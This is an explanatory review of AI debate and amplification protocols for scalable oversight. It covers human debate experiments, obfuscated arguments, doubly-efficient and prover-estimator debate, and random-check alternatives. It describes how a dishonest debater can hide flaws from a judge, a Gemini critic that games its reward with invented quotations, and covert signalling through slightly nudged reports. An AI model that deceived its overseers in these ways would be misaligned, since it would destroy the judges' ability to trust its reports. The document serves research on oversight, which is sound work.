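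Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would continue above and below the spot, and Bob then needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. The researchers did not run a formal experiment, but in informal games they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against someone who knew how to play. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a later project in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier.

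### Learning algorithms from their pieces

Christiano and colleagues ran the first amplification experiments to test whether a model can learn to solve whole problems when its teacher only knows how to split them into smaller ones. They chose five problems with known answers and wrote a program to split them, which a person would do in a real application.

One task was to find where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items. To follow an item through 40 reshuffles, the program queries the model for the item's position after 20, then for where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. The program can look up the result of a single reshuffle. At first the model answers at random, so the program can produce useful training answers only for the simplest questions. Once the model has learned those, the program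 can use the model's answers to produce training answers for slightly harder questions.

| Task | How the program splits it | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a variable in a list of assignments | Evaluate the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Apply a permutation many times | Apply it half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill one gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
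| Find the label of the tree that contains a point | Move closer to the labelled point and ask again | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

To keep these numbers low, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the splitting program and used it to generate most of the training data. They compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct final answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps, and needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning required tens of millions of correct answers. If a human expert had to supply the training signal, giving thousands of examples of how to split a question would take far less work, although Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more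 examples than these did.

Small errors could accumulate, but they did not ruin the process. To answer a question at one level, the system needed several correct answers from the level below, so its accuracy at each new level started slightly lower. The trained model learned to give the final answer directly and was free to find its own method instead of following the program's steps.

These experiments could not test whether people can split up the questions they care about, because the program supplied a correct way to split each one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but are optimistic. In their example, a person chooses between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model could estimate costs, look for risks and work out which groups each design serves badly, and the person could weigh up the answers. The split can be inefficient, because if ten copies working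 together do even 10% better than one, the single model can learn from their answer. Christiano and colleagues also note that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, problems they think copies of a model would not have.

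## Obfuscated arguments: false cases whose flaw nobody can find

The theorem about debate assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the false step in a dishonest argument. In 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI began testing debate with people, whose computing power is limited. They kept finding ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop each one, until in 2020 they found one they could not stop.

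### Physics questions for a judge who does not know the answer

Human experts stood in for highly capable AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. If the team found rules that made the physicist honest, developers might be able to train AI systems under the same rules. If no rules worked on people, that would be a bad sign for AI systems too.

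Two debaters who understood the question argued before a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed how a slinky behaves but nobody on the team could explain why, which left only the videos to debate.

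The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It had first planned to check whether debate beat both the judge's own guess and the judge's answer after reading a single explanation. It switched to the 90% target because it wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and because the target was quicker to measure. The early debates did not work reliably, even when very smart judges spent about an hour on them.

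### Exploits and rule changes

At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest one won by being evasive. For example, in a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Barnes and colleagues responded with a structured format in which each debater made an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and could object to the other's claims. One disputed objection then became the only subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

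Debaters had too few characters to define their terms, and the dishonest one took advantage of this too. Suppose the dishonest debater says that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill over. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

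The team's answer was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of a debater saved at the moment it made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. Nobody can copy a person, so in human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

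*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists several more exploits and fixes. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but together misleading, so the new rules let debaters argue about whether the claims supported the answer. A dishonest debater could also keep returning the debate to the same points, so debaters now lost a small part of their score for choosing where it went next.

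Dishonest debaters could also win by being overconfident. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever is closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced this with a scoring rule under which the overconfident debater loses more when the claim is false than it gains in all the other cases.

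### The argument they could not stop

Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that it would squirt further from one pipe, because faster-flowing water has lower pressure (Bernoulli's principle), and this seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in that pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

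An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power available. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps and neither knows which few are wrong. The dishonest debater can build such an argument with little computation. To refute it, the honest debater may have to solve a problem that is intractable for both of them, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

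Barnes and Christiano show how to build an obfuscated argument in formal logic. A debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither debater can settle. The debater then makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The opponent knows this, but cannot tell which claim to attack without knowing whether A is true.

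You can then defend either claim in the same way. To defend any claim X, you choose another unsettled statement B and claim "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X". If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After 20 rounds of splitting a false claim, the full argument has about a million final claims, exactly one of which is false. You never have to write them all out, because in each round you split only the claim your opponent attacked. Your opponent has to guess correctly 20 times in a row to reach the false one.

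In an ordinary debate, the dishonest side picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After the dishonest side has done this enough times, either the claim under discussion happens to be true, or that side has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false answer.

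The prime-counting debate of 2018 has the same weakness when the debaters have limited computing power. Suppose both know how many primes are in a huge range but can only estimate the number in each half. Alice adds eight to the true total and spreads the excess across the two halves, so neither number looks wrong. Bob has to guess which half to challenge, and he faces the same problem at every split. If it takes 20 splits to reach blocks small enough to count, there are about a million blocks, and perhaps eight contain an error. Bob will reach one with an error about once in 130,000 debates.

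Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out several years earlier that optimal play could be computationally intractable. The experiments showed that people could create this situation deliberately, in plain English, and that the result was hard to tell apart from an honest argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically", so the experiments do not show how often a fresh expert would have found them.

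### One false claim in a thousand

Suppose Alice is defending a cherry-picked social science study. She says its conclusion follows from ten claims that must all hold. Each of them rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. That makes 1,000 final claims, and one of them is false. At every level, exactly one of the ten claims Bob sees leads to the error.

If Bob can't tell which of the ten claims is false, he picks it with probability 1/10. He has to pick correctly three times in a row, so his chance of reaching the false claim is 1/1,000. In general, if every claim splits into q others that must all hold, and the debate goes down d levels, Bob's chance is 1/qᵈ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that an opponent facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than random guessing.

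Repeating the debate does not help much. For a 95% chance of catching Alice, the judge would need about 3,000 debates, with Bob guessing afresh each time. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours. Checking all 1,000 final claims directly, also at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours. Debate was meant to save the judge from checking every claim, but here it takes three times as long as checking them all.

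Choosing more cleverly which claims to check does not help much either. Li and colleagues proved a limit that applies when the only way to learn a human's verdict on a question is to ask for it. If the final questions are all different and every one must come out true, a checker who is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 900 of the 1,000 verdicts. The limit applies even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see the whole argument. To do better, Bob would need some insight into where the error is, which he lacks when the argument is obfuscated.

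If the judge can make that many checks, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments for a checker to read from beginning to end. A reader of the 2020 post suggested something similar, in which debaters write out their arguments in advance and quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a serious restriction because an AI system may reach its conclusion through a short computation, while the version a person could follow is far too long for it to produce.

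Bob is much more likely to find a flaw if a false conclusion requires many errors. If 100 of the 1,000 final claims were false, he would hit one in a tenth of the debates, and about 30 debates would give him a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it holds unless it has many flaws. Theorists have since designed protocols for written computations that a judge can spot-check, and for arguments that tolerate small errors. But Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions could not be justified by arguments of either kind.

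### Why silence misleads the judge

Irving told 80,000 Hours that in these debates the honest debater tended to say that the argument was mush and must contain a flaw somewhere. The liar would answer that an opponent who knew of a flaw could point it out, and ask where it was.

In their rules, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that there were no obvious objections if no disputed ones were left. Whether that is a good assumption depends on how well the opponent can find flaws. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a long argument is sound. If the opponent would find an existing flaw 95% of the time, hearing no objection should raise the judge's confidence to about 95%. If the opponent would find it only once in a thousand times, hearing no objection should leave the judge's confidence at about 50%. The judge usually doesn't know how likely the opponent is to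 find a flaw.

Judges can't solve this by distrusting every long argument that nobody has refuted, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments that had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written down. The dishonest debater can say that those arguments must contain a mistake but that they can't find it. The judge then hears the same exchange as before, with the roles reversed. In the final claims of the honest arguments, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

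One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument looks obfuscated. The respondent called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would work, because an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, but have no argument that would convince a layperson. The honest debater can therefore have good reason to be confident but be unable to justify that confidence to the judge.

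### Do other oversight methods share the problem?

Irving thinks any scalable oversight method could run into obfuscated arguments if developers push it far enough beyond what people can supervise. He named amplification and constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges outputs against written principles. He argues that a model may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it. If the evidence against it should decide the question, the method rewards the wrong answer. He told 80,000 Hours that this was not certain but was "a pretty good shot".

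Amplification has no opponent and nobody who gains by lying, so it is less obvious how the problem would arise. According to a reply under the 2020 post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model doesn't know how to answer. The person might receive ten confident answers and combine them into a wrong conclusion. Someone would have to unpack the whole tree of questions to distinguish this from a good split.

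The first amplification experiments avoided this by having a program split the questions, but it could easily happen when people decide how to split questions about, say, a social science study. Those people would choose a bad split only by accident, whereas a dishonest debater looks for one. Amplification creates no comparable pressure unless developers also let the model propose the splits and reward it when people approve of the result. Irving's argument therefore shows that amplification can fail in this way, but not that it would fail as often as debate.

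The argument is stronger for methods in which a model supervises itself. Suppose a model writes an answer, a copy of it looks for flaws, and the developer rewards answers in which the copy finds none. Training then discourages only the flaws that the copy can find. An answer with a well-hidden flaw gets the same reward as a sound one, even though nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues' experiments with hurried human evaluators had much the same result.

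The argument doesn't apply when a check works without anyone having to spot the flaw. A computer that checks a formal proof goes through every line, so it catches a false step however long the proof is. The argument also has little bearing on training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, where nobody makes an argument and the danger comes from the labeller's own mistakes.

### What language models have done so far

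Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments, and that training is likely to drift towards it in some settings. They cite the human debates, in which people were deliberately trying to break the rules. In the experiments with language models described below, the cheating was much cruder.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both sides of debates about competition-style mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The critic learned to point out steps the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations,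 falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and writing in bold and capital letters.

Invented quotations are not obfuscated arguments, because the solver can refute them by pointing to the original text. But the experiment gave the models little opportunity to obfuscate. The critic could write at most 150 words, and the solver could reply only once. The judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so a capable judge could ignore a confusing argument and solve the problem itself. The researchers also relied on a partly automated reading of the transcripts and say they don't fully understand which kinds of cheating debate prevents.

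A side experiment in the same work comes closer to the honest debater's problem. The researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. So a model that can learn to recognise a wrong solution may still struggle to show a judge that it is wrong. However, the researchers suspect this happened because the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy, not because the flaws were impossible to find.

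Researchers also can't learn much about obfuscation from current debates because accuracy decays after a couple of turns, as Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026, which keeps the debates shallow. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that most of the benefit to the judge came from the critic's first message, and that removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing. In the mathematics debates, a rebuttal helped only when the researchers had weakened the judge.

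If an argument has a single level of ten claims, an honest debater who guesses at random will still find the false one a tenth of the time, which may be enough to discourage lying over a long training run. Obfuscation becomes much more effective when the argument is several levels deep. A direct test would need debates of that depth about conclusions both models can tell are false. Researchers could then count how often the honest model names the faulty step.

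## Protocols for claims with a written, checkable computation

Obfuscated arguments defeat an honest debater who doesn't have the resources to check every part of the argument. If the argument is short enough to write out in full, the honest debater can go through it line by line and find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, uses this idea. It applies when a claim comes with a procedure, which is a list of instructions that would settle the claim if somebody carried them all out. Some of the instructions need human judgement.

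One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes the plan:

- Search the literature for studies.
- Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.
- Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
- Pool the results statistically and look for reasons why the studies differ.

A computer can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement. If the search finds 1,000 studies and an expert needs ten minutes to judge each one, the judging takes about 167 hours, which is far too long for a single training example.

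### One accusation and one check

Assume for now that people always give the same answer to the same question. The debate then has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Where the procedure needs a human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

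If Alice has done everything correctly, Bob has no error to point to. If her conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing his steps with hers. For example, suppose Alice excludes a well-run trial that found no benefit from caffeine, writing that it has a clear flaw. Bob points to that entry, an expert spends ten minutes checking the trial, and Alice loses.

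"Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the procedure itself, and the judge needs far less. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, the honest side might have to simulate exponentially many steps.

Alice and Bob also rely on human judgement throughout, but they predict it from their training, so only the judge's question takes a person's time. After deployment, developers can run the debate without humans and trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. This requires the debaters to predict human answers very accurately on any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do.

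The judge must be able to look up one entry in a long transcript without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this ability in their definition of cross-examination, along with the right to question separate copies of a debater, which Barnes and colleagues had introduced. With language models, a developer can get the same effect as questioning a separate copy by deleting the earlier messages before asking the question.

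Another version has no cross-examination. It uses the halving game from the 2018 proof, with Alice stating the contents of the computer's memory at each halfway point. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The judge has to read a full copy of the memory in each round, so the judge's work is small only if the procedure uses little memory.

### When experts disagree

Experts would often disagree about whether a flaw is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider a human-judgement oracle that answers at random, saying yes to each question with some fixed probability. In this case Alice writes down that probability, for example 75% if that share of experts would call a study flawed. The procedure then needs a yes or no to continue, so someone has to draw one at random.

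If Alice made the draw alone, she could claim that every borderline study came out in her favour. Irving and colleagues met the same problem in 2018 with debates about computations that involve chance. In the new protocol, Alice and Bob make the draw together. Cross-examination lets each of them supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the entry reads "flawed". The result is random as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

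Bob can stop the debate at any entry and dispute the probability Alice gave. The judge then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the conclusion at the end of the transcript.

### The Lipschitz condition

Now that Alice reports probabilities, she can tell many lies that are each too small to detect. Suppose the conclusion holds only if people answer yes to all 1,000 questions, and they answer yes to each one 99.8% of the time. All 1,000 answers will then be yes in only about 14% of runs. If Alice reports 100% for every question, the conclusion looks certain, although each report is off by just 0.2 percentage points.

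Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the procedure. Write M for the procedure, O for the real human answers, and O′ for any other set of answers. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

|P[M with O accepts x] − P[M with O′ accepts x]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any single question).

So if the probability of a yes shifts by no more than 0.01 on any question, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than 0.01 × K. In the example where all 1,000 judgements must be yes, K is over 400. If the conclusion instead follows the majority of the 1,000 judgements, and people say yes to each question 75% of the time, K is below 4. To overturn that majority, Alice would have to misreport the probability of a yes by about 0.25 on nearly every question.

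The theorem covers procedures that reach the right answer at least two thirds of the time. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is false, she wins with probability at most 2/5, however she plays. Holding about 100 debates and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to roughly 2%.

The costs below omit constant factors. T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to a human.

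| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving game | T log T | S log T | 1 |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Random answers, cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Without a debate, carrying out the procedure could take up to T human judgements, so the last version saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

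The constant factors matter a great deal. With the constants in the published proof, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one objection, even when K is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and anyone using the protocol would accept a less precise check, but such a check would miss bigger lies. With 100 raters, the judge can measure the share who say yes to within about 8 percentage points. If K is 4, undetected errors of that size at every entry could change the probability of the conclusion by about a third, enough to make a false claim appear true. With 1,000 raters, the possible change falls to about 0.11. But 1,000 raters at ten minutes each take 167 hours, the same time one expert would need to judge every study. The protocol saves time on much larger procedures, because the raters still take 167 hours when there are 100,000 judgements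 instead of 1,000.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, object that because the judge has to tolerate small errors, Alice can nudge her reports slightly up or down to signal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question and still win the debate. Each nudge reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that Bob also look for errors that persist over a stretch of rounds, which limits this kind of signalling but means more work for the judge. The theorem still holds because the verdict is correct, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what else a transcript communicates.

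### Letting the AI system write the plan

The researcher can also ask Alice whether caffeine improves learning and have her write the plan herself, justify each part and carry it out. The procedure then has two parts: checking that every step of the justification is clearly correct, and executing the plan. Bob can object to either part. Complexity theorists call Alice's plan and justification a *witness*, meaning a proposed solution that others can check.

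The amounts of computation in the table assume that the honest side already has the witness. Finding a good plan may be much harder than checking one, and the theorem doesn't limit how much work finding it takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these problems are arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and argues that it will work.

### When nobody can write out the transcript

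Doubly-efficient debate gets around obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form that people can judge. She can't always do this. If each claim in an argument rests on ten others, there are a million final claims after six levels and a trillion after twelve. At a million claims a second, writing out a trillion would take her about 12 days.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a human-checkable version of an AI system's reasoning should exist, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations and, on a standard assumption, one can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be enormous. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data whose full justification might be as long as the training data itself.

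Alice can write much less if she expands only the part of her argument that Bob disputes. Suppose her reasoning takes 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and she can expand each one into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument would have a million steps. If she writes the short version and expands only the one step Bob picks, she writes 2,000.

This fails when neither debater can answer the questions in the 1,000 short steps, because the short version can then be an obfuscated argument. Bob would have to expand all 1,000 steps to find the wrong one, which brings the total back to a million.

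The same post proposes a partial remedy. Bob could construct questions similar to the ones in Alice's argument, but to which he already knows the answers, and challenge her to solve them. If she fails, she probably couldn't answer the original questions either. The post reports cases where this works and others where it doesn't.

### Checking a single system at random

When the steps can be written out, Bob's job is to find the wrong one. The main idea of *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi of MIT, is that if a false conclusion always requires many wrong steps, the judge can find one by checking steps at random and doesn't need Bob. They call a procedure ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong.

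In their cheapest protocol, Alice carries out the procedure and records every question and answer. The judge then has to be sure of three things:

- **Alice can't change her answers later.** She sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the whole list. She can later reveal any entry and prove that it was on the original list, but she can't alter an entry without breaking the cryptography.
- **The conclusion follows from the list.** Alice proves that the procedure reaches her conclusion if it uses the answers she recorded. This step involves no human judgement, because the answers are now just data. The standard single-prover methods that fail with a human-judgement oracle therefore work here.
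- **Most of the answers are right.** The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, asks Alice to reveal them, and puts those questions to a human.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the random checks find none of the errors is at most about 14%. If fewer are wrong, the conclusion is still correct because the procedure is robust. When ε is 5%, the judge asks 40 questions, and asking 90 would reduce the chance of missing all the errors to 1%. The number of questions doesn't depend on how many judgements the procedure needs in total.

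This protocol is secure only against a prover with limited computing power, because one with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a version that is secure against unlimited computing power. This version takes many more rounds of messages, and it needs more human judgements when the answer to one question determines the next question.

Their other protocol needs only one oracle query, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point and checks that the oracle gives the right answer there. A false answer would almost certainly show up, for the same reason that random points expose false polynomials in the proof of IP = PSPACE. A person couldn't answer a query at such a point, but a fixed database could serve as the oracle,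 because any database can be extended into a low-degree polynomial. However, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so somebody still has to do a lot of work to answer the query.

### Which claims each approach can handle

Random checks don't suit claims that a single error can overturn. *How to Avoid Debate* opens with the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one passage out of 1,000 is bad, the claim that the contract is correct is false, so the procedure isn't robust, and random checks would probably miss the bad passage. No single-prover protocol can avoid this problem for every procedure, because if the result depends on every human answer and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all. In a debate with fixed human answers, Bob points to the bad passage.

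The caffeine review is more fragile than it looks. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 studies should be included. If ε is 5%, the conclusion has to survive any 50 wrong decisions. Alice could then exclude 50 of the 60 good studies and keep the ten most favourable, which few reviews would survive. If the conclusion can withstand only five wrong decisions, ε is 0.5% and the judge needs 400 checks, or 67 hours of expert time.

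Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making procedures more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against accidental mistakes but does little against a prover who chooses where to lie. If five people judge each of the contract's 1,000 passages, Alice can hide one bad passage by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers. The judge would need over 3,000 checks to rule that out, more than the 1,000 judgements needed to read the whole contract once.

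When human answers are random, debate also needs a form of robustness, called the Lipschitz condition. This is a weaker requirement than surviving a given fraction of wrong answers. If human answers are fixed and a conclusion survives any fraction ε of wrong answers, then the Lipschitz constant K is at most 1/ε. But a low K doesn't guarantee that a conclusion survives wrong answers. For example, a review whose conclusion depends entirely on one landmark study has a K of about 1, but a single wrong answer can overturn it.

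Debate needs a good opponent to catch a liar, whereas with a single prover the judge's random checks are enough. The objection that debate needs two equally able AI systems has less force against doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater can beat an opponent with far more computing power. Still, the debater checking the other's claims has to be able to carry out the procedure and predict human answers, and training has to make it do so.

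Both approaches treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, so neither protects against experts who are wrong. There is also little experimental evidence for either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites doubly-efficient debate but tests the narrower question of whether debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers in domains where someone can verify them. Chen, Kalai and Xi say that researchers still need to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

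In the single-prover protocols, everyone must also agree on the whole procedure before they start. Li and colleagues contrast this with debates in which Alice breaks down a claim as she goes and expands only the parts that Bob disputes. Those debates can handle arguments too large to write out, as long as no step is too sensitive to small errors. They measure this sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory.

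## Protocols for arguments that tolerate small errors

Some arguments are too large to write out but, as Barnes and Christiano noted, hold unless they have many flaws. Two newer protocols are designed for these arguments. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. In the protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher chance of picking one that matters a lot to the conclusion.

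### Bob estimates and Alice challenges

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They start with a yes-or-no question.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability comes out yes or no, and Alice earns a small bonus if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
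3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives each sub-claim a yes or a no, and a fixed rule combines them into a result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said Bob's probability p for the claim was too low, she earns the result minus p. If she said it was too high, she earns p minus the result.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with higher stakes.
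6. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and their answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The middle rounds test whether his probabilities are consistent. If he says a claim is 80% likely but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply 50%, Alice can earn an average of 0.3 times that round's stake by saying that 80% is too high.

The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If ρ is 4 and Alice splits claims three times, the bonus is 1/256, the three splitting rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human check has a stake of 1.

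### Why a hidden flaw earns nothing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use factoring to illustrate the problem. A fast test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but no known polynomial-time method can find its factors on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess which range to attack.

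In prover-estimator debate, Bob starts by saying the number is almost certainly not prime, so Alice almost certainly misses the bonus. He then gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice has to pick a range and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she says 10% is too high, she is right nine times in ten and earns 0.1 each time. One time in ten, she picks the range with the factor and loses 0.9. Her average earnings are 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says 10% is too low, her average is also zero.

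Alice can do better only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. When a reader asked about this case under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving replied that the proof assumes both debaters have similar abilities, for example because they are copies of the same model. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against. Irving thinks that if the two are similar and Bob can look at Alice's context or thoughts, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him.

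### Stability

An honest Alice has the opposite problem, because Bob can spread a large error over many sub-claims. Suppose her claim is true and depends on 100 sub-claims all being true. Bob says the claim is certainly false. To be consistent, he says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each sub-claim a 99% probability, which is only one percentage point too low, although he was wrong by 100 points about the main claim. Alice can therefore win little by challenging any one of them.

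Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call stability. A decomposition of a claim into sub-claims is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε. This bound must hold even when the errors are correlated, as they are when Bob says that exactly one sub-claim fails. In that example, ρ is 100. If ρ were 4, Bob would have to be wrong by at least 25 points about some sub-claim to be wrong by 100 points about the main claim.

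An honest Alice always picks the sub-claim where Bob's error is largest. That error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ each round, but the stake grows by the same factor, so Bob gains nothing by passing a smaller error down to the next round. The human check then exposes whatever error is left.

Barnes pointed out in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the 2025 version of the definition seemed to require the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its sub-claims. This would exclude every argument in which errors accumulate. A later revision allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level. It also corrects the definition to cover sub-claim estimates that go wrong together.

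### What the theorem guarantees

Besides stability, the theorem requires that an honest Alice can give the correct answer to every sub-claim in her argument. Both conditions have to hold for nearly all questions. If there are d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- **An honest Alice earns a reward.** On nearly every question, her average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power Bob has.
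- **A dishonest Alice earns less.** For every strategy she might follow, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a small margin. Bob's computation is a limited multiple of hers.

If Alice answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her reward to about 80% of what she would get by being honest. When stability and provability each fail on at most 1% of questions and the other margins are equally small, she answers less than 5% of questions incorrectly at equilibrium.

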